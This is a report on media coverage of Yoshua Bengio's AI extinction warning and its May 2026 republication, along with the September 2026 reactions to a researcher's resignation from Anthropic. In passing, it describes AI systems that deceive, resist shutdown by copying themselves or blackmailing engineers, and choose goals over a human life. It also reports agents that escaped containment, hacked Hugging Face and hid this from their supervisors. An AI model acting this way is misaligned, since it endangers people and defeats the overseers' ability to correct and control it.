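# Reactions to Yoshua Bengio's Ten-Year Extinction Warning of May 2026

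## What Bengio said and how it became news in May 2026

In May 2026, news sites reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in artificial intelligence, had warned that machines far more intelligent than people could make humanity extinct within ten years. His remarks came from a Wall Street Journal interview published seven months earlier, on 1 October 2025. He did not put a date on extinction in any of the sentences the press quoted from it.

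### Bengio and LawZero

Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993. He is known for his work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, in which networks with many layers of simple units learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. He and his colleagues introduced an early neural language model that represented words as lists of numbers, so that the network could apply what it learned about one word to similar words. In 2019 he received the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. According to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), they won it for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Journalists often call the three men the godfathers of AI. Bengio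 also founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and was its scientific director until 2025.

His research changed direction in 2023. Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) write for the World Economic Forum that he was trying out ChatGPT early that year. In March he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He later told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" at the time because he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Hinton also grew worried, but LeCun has said he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

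In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montréal. LawZero (2025) said it was founded because of evidence that the most advanced models were developing dangerous behaviours, including "deception, self-preservation, and goal misalignment". It began with $30 million and a team of more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Its backers included the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

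The laboratory's main project is a system that Bengio calls Scientist AI. Most AI companies are building agentic systems, which pursue goals by taking actions such as browsing the web, running code and carrying out multi-step tasks. Scientist AI would only predict what is true and would have no goals of its own. Fortune (2025) reported that, when given a question, it would return the probability that an answer is correct. It could also monitor an agent made by someone else, estimating whether the agent's next action would do harm. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work, according to LawZero (2026).

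### Superintelligence, misalignment and preservation goals

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some articles about Bengio use "hyperintelligent" for the same thing. His warning is about what could happen if companies build such machines, although he takes the behaviour of existing models as an early sign of trouble.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. A system that learns to cheat on a test because cheating raises its score is misaligned, even if it isn't malicious.

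Bengio uses the phrase "preservation goals" for an AI's aim of stopping people from changing it, ending it, or changing the goals they gave it. In January 2026 he explained on the World Economic Forum's podcast how such an aim could arise without anyone building it in. A system that has been given a mission cannot complete it if engineers switch the system off or replace it with a newer one, and a capable enough system can work this out. It then has a reason to resist, because "in order to achieve almost any mission you need to preserve yourself". Bengio said such a system might copy itself to other computers or blackmail the engineer in charge of the change. The interviewer, reminded of the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, asked whether this meant that the AI was conscious. Bengio replied that the argument does not depend on consciousness, which he considers hard to test scientifically.

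He had given the Journal another explanation for the same behaviour, arguing that models learn deceit because their training teaches them to "mostly imitate humans", and humans "lie and deceive and will try to protect themselves". Futurism's *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction* has the fullest version of these remarks. If a model picked up self-protection from human writing, different training data might remove it, but a model that protects itself to complete its mission would have a reason to do so as long as it had a mission.

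### The October interview

The quotations that have circulated since October 2025 come more from other outlets' reports of the interview than from the Journal's own text. The Independent's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns again that it could lead to the end of humanity* is among the fullest of these. It overlaps heavily with Futurism's report, and the wording matches where both quote the same remark, so there is little reason to doubt the individual quotations. However, the reports don't preserve the order in which Bengio spoke or the questions he was answering.

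Bengio's central claim was that machines "way smarter than us" with their own preservation goals would be dangerous, "like creating a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us". Such a competitor would not need a body, because it could influence people "through persuasion, through threats, through manipulation of public opinion". His example was an AI that helps a terrorist build a virus that could cause new pandemics. He presented this as one of the ways machines "can get things to be done in the world through people", while Futurism took it as a case of humans using AI as a weapon against other humans. He also cited recent experiments in which an AI that had to choose between its given goals and a human life "might choose the death of the human".

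Much of the interview, as The Independent reports it, was about companies. Bengio said that many people inside the AI companies were worried, and that working at a firm pushing the frontier may produce "an optimistic bias". He wanted independent third parties to examine the companies' safety methods. He added that both governments and the businesses that deploy AI should demand evidence that it is trustworthy. Markets could push developers in the right direction, he said, if their customers understood how much remains unknown.

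The headlines drew on two further remarks. Bengio gave a timeline of five to ten years and warned that it might be three. He also said that extinction, and lesser catastrophes such as the destruction of democracies, are so bad that with "only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable".

### Fortune's two versions

Fortune published its article on the interview, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), the same day, shortly after noon in New York. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* is a shortened title; the full headline also mentions the machines' "preservation goals" and ends with "within 10 years". On the morning of 12 May 2026 the magazine ran the piece again with a few small changes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) has the same headline, the same photograph, the same three long quotations from Bengio and the same sentence about five to ten years.

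| Passage | 1 October 2025 | 12 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' releases | "In the past six months", "new models or upgrades" | "In the past year", "several new models or upgrades" |
| Forecasts that AI will surpass human intelligence | Sam Altman of OpenAI "even predicted" it by the end of the decade; others "have said" sooner | Altman "has predicted" it; others "claim" sooner |
| What Bengio considers a potential threat | "this rapid development" | "this rapid pace" |
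| Source of the first quotation | "told the Wall Street Journal" | "told the Wall Street Journal in October" |
| Founding of LawZero | "In June" | "Last year" |
| Note at the end | None | A version of the story ran on Fortune.com on 1 October 2025 |

Fortune disclosed the age of the material twice, in the middle of the article and at the bottom, but a reader who saw only the headline and date could not have known it. The revision also updated the material around the forecast to May 2026 but left the forecast itself unchanged. Five to ten years from the interview is October 2030 to October 2035. Under a May 2026 date, the same words seem to point to 2031 to 2036, as if Bengio had reconsidered the question and reached the same answer.

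Fortune's May 2026 article relies wholly on statements Bengio made in October 2025, so it is a poor guide to what he thought in May. It also leaves out the magazine's own January 2026 report, which described his shift to a more optimistic outlook as "striking". That optimism was about a technical remedy, the work at LawZero, and did not retract the October warning. He was still not optimistic about the industry. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published in September 2026, he spoke of "an unprecedented threat" and of AI agents that had acted dangerously against instructions.

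Fortune also seems to have replaced the old text with the new one. A copy of the article saved in April 2026 still has the October date and wording, but a copy of Quiroz-Gutierrez's October page saved in early June has the May date and wording. Anyone who followed an old link to the article that summer would probably have seen it presented as recent news.

On 16 May the technology site The Next Web covered the story in *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, whose headline ends "within a decade". The article adds some background that Fortune lacked, including Bengio's estimate that LawZero's first $30 million would pay for about 18 months of basic research. It also explains where the story came from, but wrongly says that Fortune had republished the interview that week. Fortune had republished its own article about the interview. The Next Web also wrote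 that Bengio had "renewed his warning", but it was Fortune that renewed it by republishing the article.

### The headline and the words

Two passages near the end of Fortune's article bear on the phrase "within 10 years". In the first, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Bengio's prediction that people "could start seeing major risks from AI models in five to 10 years". The second, directly below it, is the quotation about extinction, democracies and the 1% chance, which gives no timeframe for extinction. Fortune's headline applies the timeframe from the first passage to the extinction mentioned in the second.

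Joining the statements changes their meaning. A major risk means that a disaster has become possible, and a society can live with that possibility for a long time, as the world has with nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Expecting major risks from AI to appear in 2033 is therefore different from predicting that everyone will be dead by 2035. Bengio used the 1% figure as an example of a low chance that would still be too high, not as an estimate.

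The condition attached to the warning was also dropped. The reporters for Fortune and The Independent both understood Bengio to be describing what could happen if nobody acted. In Fortune's article, the sentence about five to ten years begins with "Otherwise" and follows a paragraph on outside scrutiny of AI companies and on LawZero's attempt to build a safer kind of system. The Independent uses the word the same way, after Bengio's demands on companies and governments.

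Fortune's headline does use the verb "risks". Bengio plainly counts extinction among the catastrophes at stake, and if the major risks he expects include a risk of extinction, "humanity risks extinction within 10 years" is a defensible summary of his view. But most readers who see "extinction" and "within 10 years" in one line will take the years as the time left, and no quoted sentence of Bengio's supports that. The 1% remark and the five to ten years may be close together only by an accident of editing. The Independent prints the 1% remark well before the five to ten years, with several paragraphs about companies in between, and Futurism prints the 1% remark without a time frame.

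Neither Fortune nor The Independent quotes the words in which Bengio gave the figure of five to ten years, so their reports don't establish exactly what he expected in that time. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the risks could start to appear in that period, while The Independent makes the stronger claim that they "could be inevitable" within it. The Independent does quote what Bengio said next: "But we should be feeling the urgency in case it's just three years". Without his preceding words, "it" could mean the time until machines overtake people, until AI first does serious harm, or until something worse. Only the Journal's full text could show which he meant.

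Fortune left the three years out of both versions. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote instead that people should prepare in case the risks "crop up earlier than expected". So the magazine made the outcome sound more definite than Bengio's quoted words allow and dropped the most urgent date he gave. Three years from the interview is October 2028, two years before the start of the range Fortune printed.

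## How the media framed the warning

The May story got little coverage. Fortune ran it on 12 May 2026, and The Next Web, a European technology site, followed on 16 May. Almost all other coverage copied or summarized one of those two articles. Neither outlet quoted anyone who disagreed with Bengio, and neither called his view controversial.

Two websites each reposted a full article. Creative Collaboration's *Yoshua Bengio warns hyperintelligent AI with “preservation goals” could threaten human extinction* (2026) is The Next Web's text under another headline, including the advertisement for The Next Web's newsletter. The second website, a blog, carried the May article by Quiroz-Gutierrez and labelled it a "Review". Other sites published summaries written by AI. ovr.news' *AI Could Cause Human Extinction in a Decade* (2026) condenses The Next Web's coverage, and PulseAugur's undated *AI pioneer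 warns of extinction risk from hyperintelligent machines* condenses Fortune's.

| Page | Time frame in the headline | Bengio's credentials | Age of the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, 12 May | "within 10 years" | "One of the so-called godfathers of AI" | "in October", fourth paragraph; full date in a closing note |
| Blog repost of Quiroz-Gutierrez | "within 10 years" | Same as Fortune | Same as Fortune |
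| The Next Web, 16 May | "within a decade" | "The most-cited computer scientist alive" | October 2025, second sentence |
| Creative Collaboration, 16 May | "within 10 years" | Same as The Next Web, but not in the headline | Same as The Next Web |
| ovr.news, summary of The Next Web | "in a Decade" | "the most-cited computer scientist in the world" | Missing |
| PulseAugur, summary of Fortune | None | "AI pioneer" | Missing |

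### Authority and certainty

Both outlets emphasized Bengio's standing. Fortune mentioned his foundational work on deep learning. The Next Web put his citation count in its headline and argued that his credentials "make it difficult to dismiss his concerns as uninformed alarmism". That's partly fair, since someone who helped invent deep learning can be expected to understand the systems built with it. But a citation count measures how often other researchers have used his work, and he earned most of his citations for making networks learn rather than for forecasting their effects on the world.

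Bengio's credentials don't set him apart from his opponents. The Next Web reported that he shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, but didn't mention that LeCun has disagreed with the other two about catastrophic risk for years. A reader could easily assume that all three laureates agreed about the risk.

The site did look for people who agreed with Bengio. It cited the 2023 statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which researchers and company heads had signed. It also cited a report that one of Anthropic's models had escaped its test environment and emailed a researcher. It questioned only whether Bengio's remedy, LawZero, could keep pace on $30 million with companies that spend tens of billions a year, and it did not challenge his assessment of the danger.

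The Next Web's headline is stronger than its article. The headline says AI "could make humanity extinct within a decade", while the opening sentence says "an existential threat" could arrive in that time. In the eleventh of fourteen paragraphs, The Next Web refers instead to "major risks" in five to ten years, which matches what Fortune had reported. In the same paragraph, it describes Bengio's framing as "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and explains that he thinks even a small chance of such outcomes is unacceptable.

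As at Fortune, the headline and the text differ on whether ten years is the time until the danger begins or until humanity ends. They do not contradict each other on probability, because the headline includes the word "could".

The article is less careful again in its last paragraph, where The Next Web wrote that the question for Bengio "is not whether AI will become dangerous" but whether today's systems will develop goals of their own. That makes the danger sound settled, which none of his quoted remarks supports. The paragraph also calls his contribution "not a policy prescription", although two paragraphs earlier the site reported his call for independent outsiders to examine the companies' safety methods.

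Fortune's article was more restrained than its headline. Quiroz-Gutierrez used the word "claims" three times for what Bengio said and wrote that the companies "could be bringing us closer" to extinction. But he gave no reason to doubt the claims and cited no one who doubted them.

### What copying did to the story

The reposts copied the whole article, including the age of the interview. Creative Collaboration filed it under "Sci-Fi", probably because its other categories, which include cars, gadgets and gaming, fit no better. Its headline, which contains the odd phrase "threaten human extinction", may be The Next Web's original, since the rest of the text matches The Next Web's article so exactly.

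The summaries left out more details. ovr.news filed the story under "Solutions that work" and dated it 16 May 2026 without mentioning that the interview was from October 2025, which made a seven-month-old interview look like a new warning. It gave Bengio's range of five to ten years as ten. It also reported that LawZero's funding "currently covers about 18 months", but that was Bengio's estimate of how long the first $30 million would last, and the laboratory was already eleven months old.

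Two outlets dropped qualifiers from Bengio's remark about experiments. Bengio said that an AI forced to choose between its goals and a human life "might choose the death of the human". The Next Web dropped the "might" and wrote that an AI, "forced to choose", had chosen the death. ovr.news also left out the forced choice, describing experiments in which AI "prioritized assigned goals over human safety". Without that condition, the result sounds like a description of how AI ordinarily behaves.

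PulseAugur, which used a small Google model to write its summary, mislabeled the Fortune article as an "opinion piece from a prominent AI researcher". A business reporter had written the article from another newspaper's interview. Anyone who trusted the label would think Bengio had just published his own argument. On the disputed point, though, the summary is more accurate than Fortune's headline, because it refers to "catastrophic outcomes within the next decade" rather than extinction and qualifies the phrase with "potentially".

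One machine-written digest from June 2026 wrongly attributed the warning to Geoffrey Hinton and included a fabricated claim that he had cut his timeline from 30 years to 10. Fortune's headline may have contributed to the misattribution, because it credits the warning to an unnamed "AI godfather", a nickname journalists also use for Hinton.

In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was greater than 10%. 董 reports in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?") that Hinton said 10% was not unreasonable and that the risk was very hard to estimate. The summary above that article nevertheless gives his estimate as more than 10%. A human journalist's work can therefore contain much the same kind of error in the few lines that most people read.

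### How far the story travelled

Searches in Spanish, German, French and Chinese found no reports of the May story. Its international coverage therefore consists of an American magazine, a European site that publishes in English, and a few websites that copy or summarise other people's articles, which is too little to call a worldwide reaction.

Bengio did make news in several countries in September 2026, four months after the warning, when he had new things to say. AFP, the French news agency, interviewed him in Montréal, and The Korea Times was one of the newspapers that ran its report, under the title *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026) told readers in Quebec about a new round of warnings from leading researchers, with a photograph of Bengio and the Canadian and German ministers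 responsible for AI. People who remember Bengio's warning as a big international story in 2026 may well be thinking of the September coverage.

### The October 2025 coverage

The interview had drawn more attention when it was new. The Independent's headline included the word "again", so readers could see that Bengio had been issuing such warnings for some time. Other outlets varied widely in how certain they made extinction sound.

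Futurism published the most alarming version of the warning. Its headline says humanity is "barreling straight toward" extinction, and its photo caption attributes to Bengio the claim that smarter machines "will ultimately lead to the end of humanity". The article's text is milder, describing "a dark path that could lead to the end of humankind", and then quotes Bengio saying that a 1% chance is unacceptable. That quotation contradicts the caption, because someone who thought extinction was certain would have no reason to argue about a 1% chance.

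Bengio had also objected to this kind of certainty in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He asked people on both sides to avoid overconfident statements. He thought "expressing certainty of upcoming doom" was as incompatible with an open mind as ridiculing other people's views as science fiction.

Some of the October reports were second-hand, though readers could not easily tell. *Bengio warns hyper-AI preservation goals threaten humanity* (Çıtak, 2025) appeared on the technology site Dataconomy the day after the interview was published, and TechBriefly's *Bengio warns AI race could lead to human extinction* (2025) followed four days later. Both credit the quotations to the Wall Street Journal, but they make the same points in the same order as Quiroz-Gutierrez's article in Fortune. Both also end with a notice that the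 Fortune Global Forum will take place in Riyadh on 26 and 27 October. Fortune prints notices for its own conferences at the foot of its articles. Most likely, someone or some program reworded the whole Fortune page and included the notice by mistake.

These two reports add no evidence of what Bengio said, although a search engine would show them as separate sources. They are more accurate than the report they are based on in one respect, because neither puts a time frame in its headline and both say in the text that major risks could emerge in five to ten years.

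Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio Warns Preservation‑Driven AI Could Imperil Humanity Within a Decade* is a short but careful digest. "Imperil" is a fair word for what he described. The five bullet points place the experiments in "constrained scenarios", apply the five-to-ten-year timeframe to "severe harms", and include the warning that dangers could surface in three years, which Fortune left out.

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also has an entry on the interview in its public database of harm and possible harm from AI. The entry, *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Warns of Existential Risk from Advanced AI*, classes the news as an "AI Hazard", meaning circumstances in which AI could plausibly lead to an incident, and lists death among the types of harm. This is not an official finding that the risk is real. An AI system generated both the summary and the reasons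 for the classification, and a disclaimer on the page says the contents should not be reported as the views of the OECD or its members. The entry treats the threat as plausible because an article describes it as plausible, not because of any new event or test result.

### Fortune's second run of another Bengio story

Fortune had re-dated a Bengio story before. On 19 December 2025, Royle (2025), in *The scientist that helped create AI*, reported Bengio's view that AI would eventually take over all work, including trades such as plumbing. She drew on his appearance on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. The magazine republished the article on 26 March 2026, about seven weeks before it republished the extinction story. *The scientist who helped create AI* (Royle, 2026) changes "that" to "who" in the headline, uses a different photograph, adds "in late 2025" after the podcast's name,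 and ends with a note giving the December date.

As with the extinction story, the article reappeared with a later date but the same forecast, that AI will affect everyone's job "within five years". Republishing it moved the implied deadline from the end of 2030 to the spring of 2031.

The jobs and extinction headlines also each leave out a condition that Bengio stated. Fortune wrote in its headline that it is only "a matter of time" before AI wipes out every single job, but Bengio's quoted answer begins "Unless we hit a wall scientifically". Royle also wrote that democracy could collapse "in as little as two decades". The only mention of twenty years in her quotes from Bengio is his fear that his grandson might not "have a life 20 years from now". He may have given a similar figure for democracy elsewhere in the podcast, but the article doesn't include it.

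Two stories are too few to establish a policy, but they suggest that Fortune routinely reruns old pieces with a note at the end. If so, the 12 May date reflects that routine and needn't be explained by anything Bengio did that month.

### A disputed quotation from 2023

Bengio has himself disputed the headline of a BBC interview, published on 31 May 2023 as *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. In his essay later that year, he called this "a statement I never made, not to the BBC nor to any other media". By his account, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people on the inside, especially those who, like him, had built a career and an identity around bringing something good to society.

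Besides the headline, the BBC quoted Bengio as saying, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". His own account of the interview matches the BBC's on the sentence before this quotation, except that the BBC paraphrased the part about career and identity. He doesn't discuss the "You could say" sentence, and only a recording could show whether he said it. He may never have said it, or he may have said it in passing and objected to a headline that turned a half-concession into an announcement about his life's work.

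Other outlets took up the phrase and made it stronger. Fortune (2023) put it in a headline the same day, after the words "says he has regrets over his life's work". The BBC article had used the word "regretted" only of Hinton, who had recently left Google. Landymore's headline at Futurism was stronger still: *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*. As late as December 2025, Royle wrote that Bengio "regrets his life's work", and supported this with a quotation in which Bengio says he should have seen the dangers earlier. Wishing he had seen them earlier isn't quite the same as wishing he had done different work, though he may feel both.

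The 2023 coverage was better than that of May 2026 at showing readers that experts disagreed. The BBC reported LeCun's opinion that apocalyptic warnings are overblown and quoted Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who wanted attention on "very concrete harms" such as bias and misinformation. Fortune gave LeCun several paragraphs, although it opened by describing all three godfathers as calling for the industry to slow down. The difference may be due to the amount of reporting involved. The BBC was covering a live dispute the day after hundreds of experts had signed the extinction statement, whereas in May 2026 both outlets were working from an interview that someone else had conducted seven months earlier.

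### What the May coverage left out

In May 2026 Fortune warned its readers about machines with "preservation goals" but left out the most important fact, that Bengio believed he knew how to build machines without them. The magazine had itself covered this in January. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his research at LawZero, and that he was "now very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

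Bengio's optimism grew over a year that included his October interview with the Journal, so he probably believed at the time both that the companies' present course was dangerous and that a safer one existed. Goldman's January article includes both views. Bengio told her he hoped the work would be ready before AI agents become so powerful that "their misalignment causes terrible problems". She also noted that few of the researchers and organisations concerned with catastrophic risk share his confidence, a kind of qualification that the May articles lacked.

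Both May articles described LawZero, where Bengio was working on an alternative, but neither gave his view of its progress. The Next Web's account of the laboratory stops at its launch in June 2025. It omits what Goldman had reported in January about the Gates Foundation's support and the new board, which included the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

On 7 May, five days before Fortune's second run, 80,000 Hours released a newer interview with Bengio, a long podcast episode titled *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026). 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice and has a particular interest in risks from AI. Bengio repeated in the interview that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad is not acceptable", and concluded that with so much at stake, researchers should try several technical approaches at once. The remark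 about 1% is also the last thing Bengio says in Fortune's article.

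## How the public reacted

The May story drew almost no measurable public response. Searches found no forum discussion, share count or sizeable comment thread, and no politician or campaign group that took up the story. A few websites, such as Creative Collaboration and ovr.news, reposted or summarized the article, but that doesn't show what readers thought of it. People may have argued about it in private groups, where their reactions can't be measured.

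The most closely related forum post that month was about Bengio's podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, which the nonprofit itself posted to the Effective Altruism Forum. The post's score reached 39, but votes from established members carry extra weight there, so the score isn't a count of people. The forum's members already take a strong interest in AI risk, so their response is no guide to wider public opinion.

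The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI as a top issue. There is no evidence that Bengio's warning influenced these answers. They are consistent with a public that found the danger believable but rarely thought about it. Discussing the results, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make the issue matter more to people.

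### Coxon's resignation

In September, a similar warning from researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached far more people. The reactions to it were not replies to Bengio's October interview or to the May story.

On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and "gambling with our lives". AfroTech quotes more of the thread, in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said executives and senior researchers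 chose sensible-sounding words for the press but told him in private that they were afraid.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, but not fake. Coxon said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems, and he was leaving the industry altogether.

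Evan Hubinger answered within hours. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one.

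Coxon's announcement had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put the figure at over 110 million later that week, and paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) put it at 169 million by 13 September. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if they don't read it, so the number of people who read the argument will have been much lower.

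The press followed quickly. On 9 September the computing site Tom's Hardware led with Hubinger's figure in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and joked that it was slightly lower than the New York Jets' odds of reaching the play-offs. The same day, the celebrity news site TMZ covered Coxon's interview with the television presenter Anderson Cooper in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), and summarised his message as that nobody has to worry about AI wiping out the world yet.

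Bengio also responded on 9 September. 董 reports that he said scientists at the leading laboratories often notice risks months before the public sees a model, and that society needs to hear from them. Hinton and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, also voiced fears that week. By 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the top American AI companies to slow down together. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Amodei also said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", which the blogger paddo used as a title. But paddo pointed out that Amodei still planned to keep building.

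### Sanders and Trump

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his proposal to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, so it was not a response to Coxon. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on 3 September that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders, who had already asked for a pause in advanced AI development, pointed to a recent security incident. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their task. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

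Sanders briefed fellow senators in the week after Coxon's post, and on 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the bill. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, since it covers a machine only slightly better than people. Development of the most advanced systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy those systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

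Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Coxon's example may have made it easier for them to sign, although nobody quoted in the report says so. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

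President Donald Trump repeatedly rejected calls to slow down AI. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Amodei, Altman and Musk had asked for a slowdown two days earlier, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said won't happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted that as his third rejection in three days.

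Trump's reasons had more to do with China and money than with how AI systems behave. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI as a contest with China which the United States will win by regulating as little as possible. *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports his argument that regulation could drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The companies' own chief executives had started to ask for such rules. Trump also compared the safety fears to the allegations behind his first-term impeachments, which he calls hoaxes.

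Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, as wanting to "pump the brakes" until the country has mandatory safeguards and testing. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order speeding up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan. Cappelletti connects both governors' actions to the 2028 presidential race. Besides concern about extinction, these politicians faced voters who were already unhappy about jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

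### Why September was different

Nobody has tested why one warning sank and the other spread, so the explanations rest on timing and comparison.

The two claims differed slightly. Hubinger said outright something close to what Fortune had pieced together from Bengio's remarks for its headline, that AI might kill everyone within ten years. The May story also reported no new event, whereas Coxon had just resigned. We can only guess how much these differences mattered to readers, but newness can't be the whole explanation, because the October interview caused nothing on this scale when it was new.

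Hopkins argued that the endorsement from inside Anthropic mattered more than the resignation. I think the case for this is fairly good, because Hubinger was describing his own employer's work, whereas a professor can be wrong about what companies are doing.

Public attitudes also fit this explanation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet only 26% of respondents to a Politico poll, reported by Landymore, thought those leaders' extinction warnings were a marketing stunt. People who distrust an industry may still believe its leaders when they warn about their own product. But Hubinger replied so soon after Coxon posted that it is impossible to tell from the view counts how much effect each had.

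An insider's resignation had not been enough to draw this much attention in earlier cases. Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI, also criticised the company's approach to safety when he left in 2024. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's, which puts Leike's at about six million.

Earlier warnings that stated a probability did not set off a comparable panic either. Axios lists several, including Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". The lines that the press quoted from Coxon's thread contain a deadline but no percentage. Headline writers, such as those at Tom's Hardware, clearly found Hubinger's number useful, however good or bad it is as an estimate.

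In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) attributes the reaction mainly to earlier events. People had been warning about AI risk for years, he argues, but the public became receptive only after the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. There is direct evidence for this explanation among politicians, since Sanders himself cited the Hugging Face attack, but for the millions of people on X it is conjecture.

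Anthropic's coming share sale is the least supported explanation for why the warning spread. The company was weeks away from its first public sale of shares, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and some people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing. The sale gave business reporters a reason to care about the story, but the timing is the only evidence that it helped the warning spread.

### Polls on extinction

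Pollsters were asking Americans about extinction from AI long before either warning. YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 people, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a later survey with almost the same wording. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) includes a survey that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025, the month of Bengio's interview. The table lists these surveys alongside the 2026 polls.

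| Poll | Sample | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| MarketingProfs, 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | Concern about the same possibility | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025, in SmarterArticles | 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
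| YouGov, by March 2026 | Americans | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 voters | How likely extinction from AI is | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026, in Common Dreams and Landymore | Over 2,000 US adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least "moderate" |
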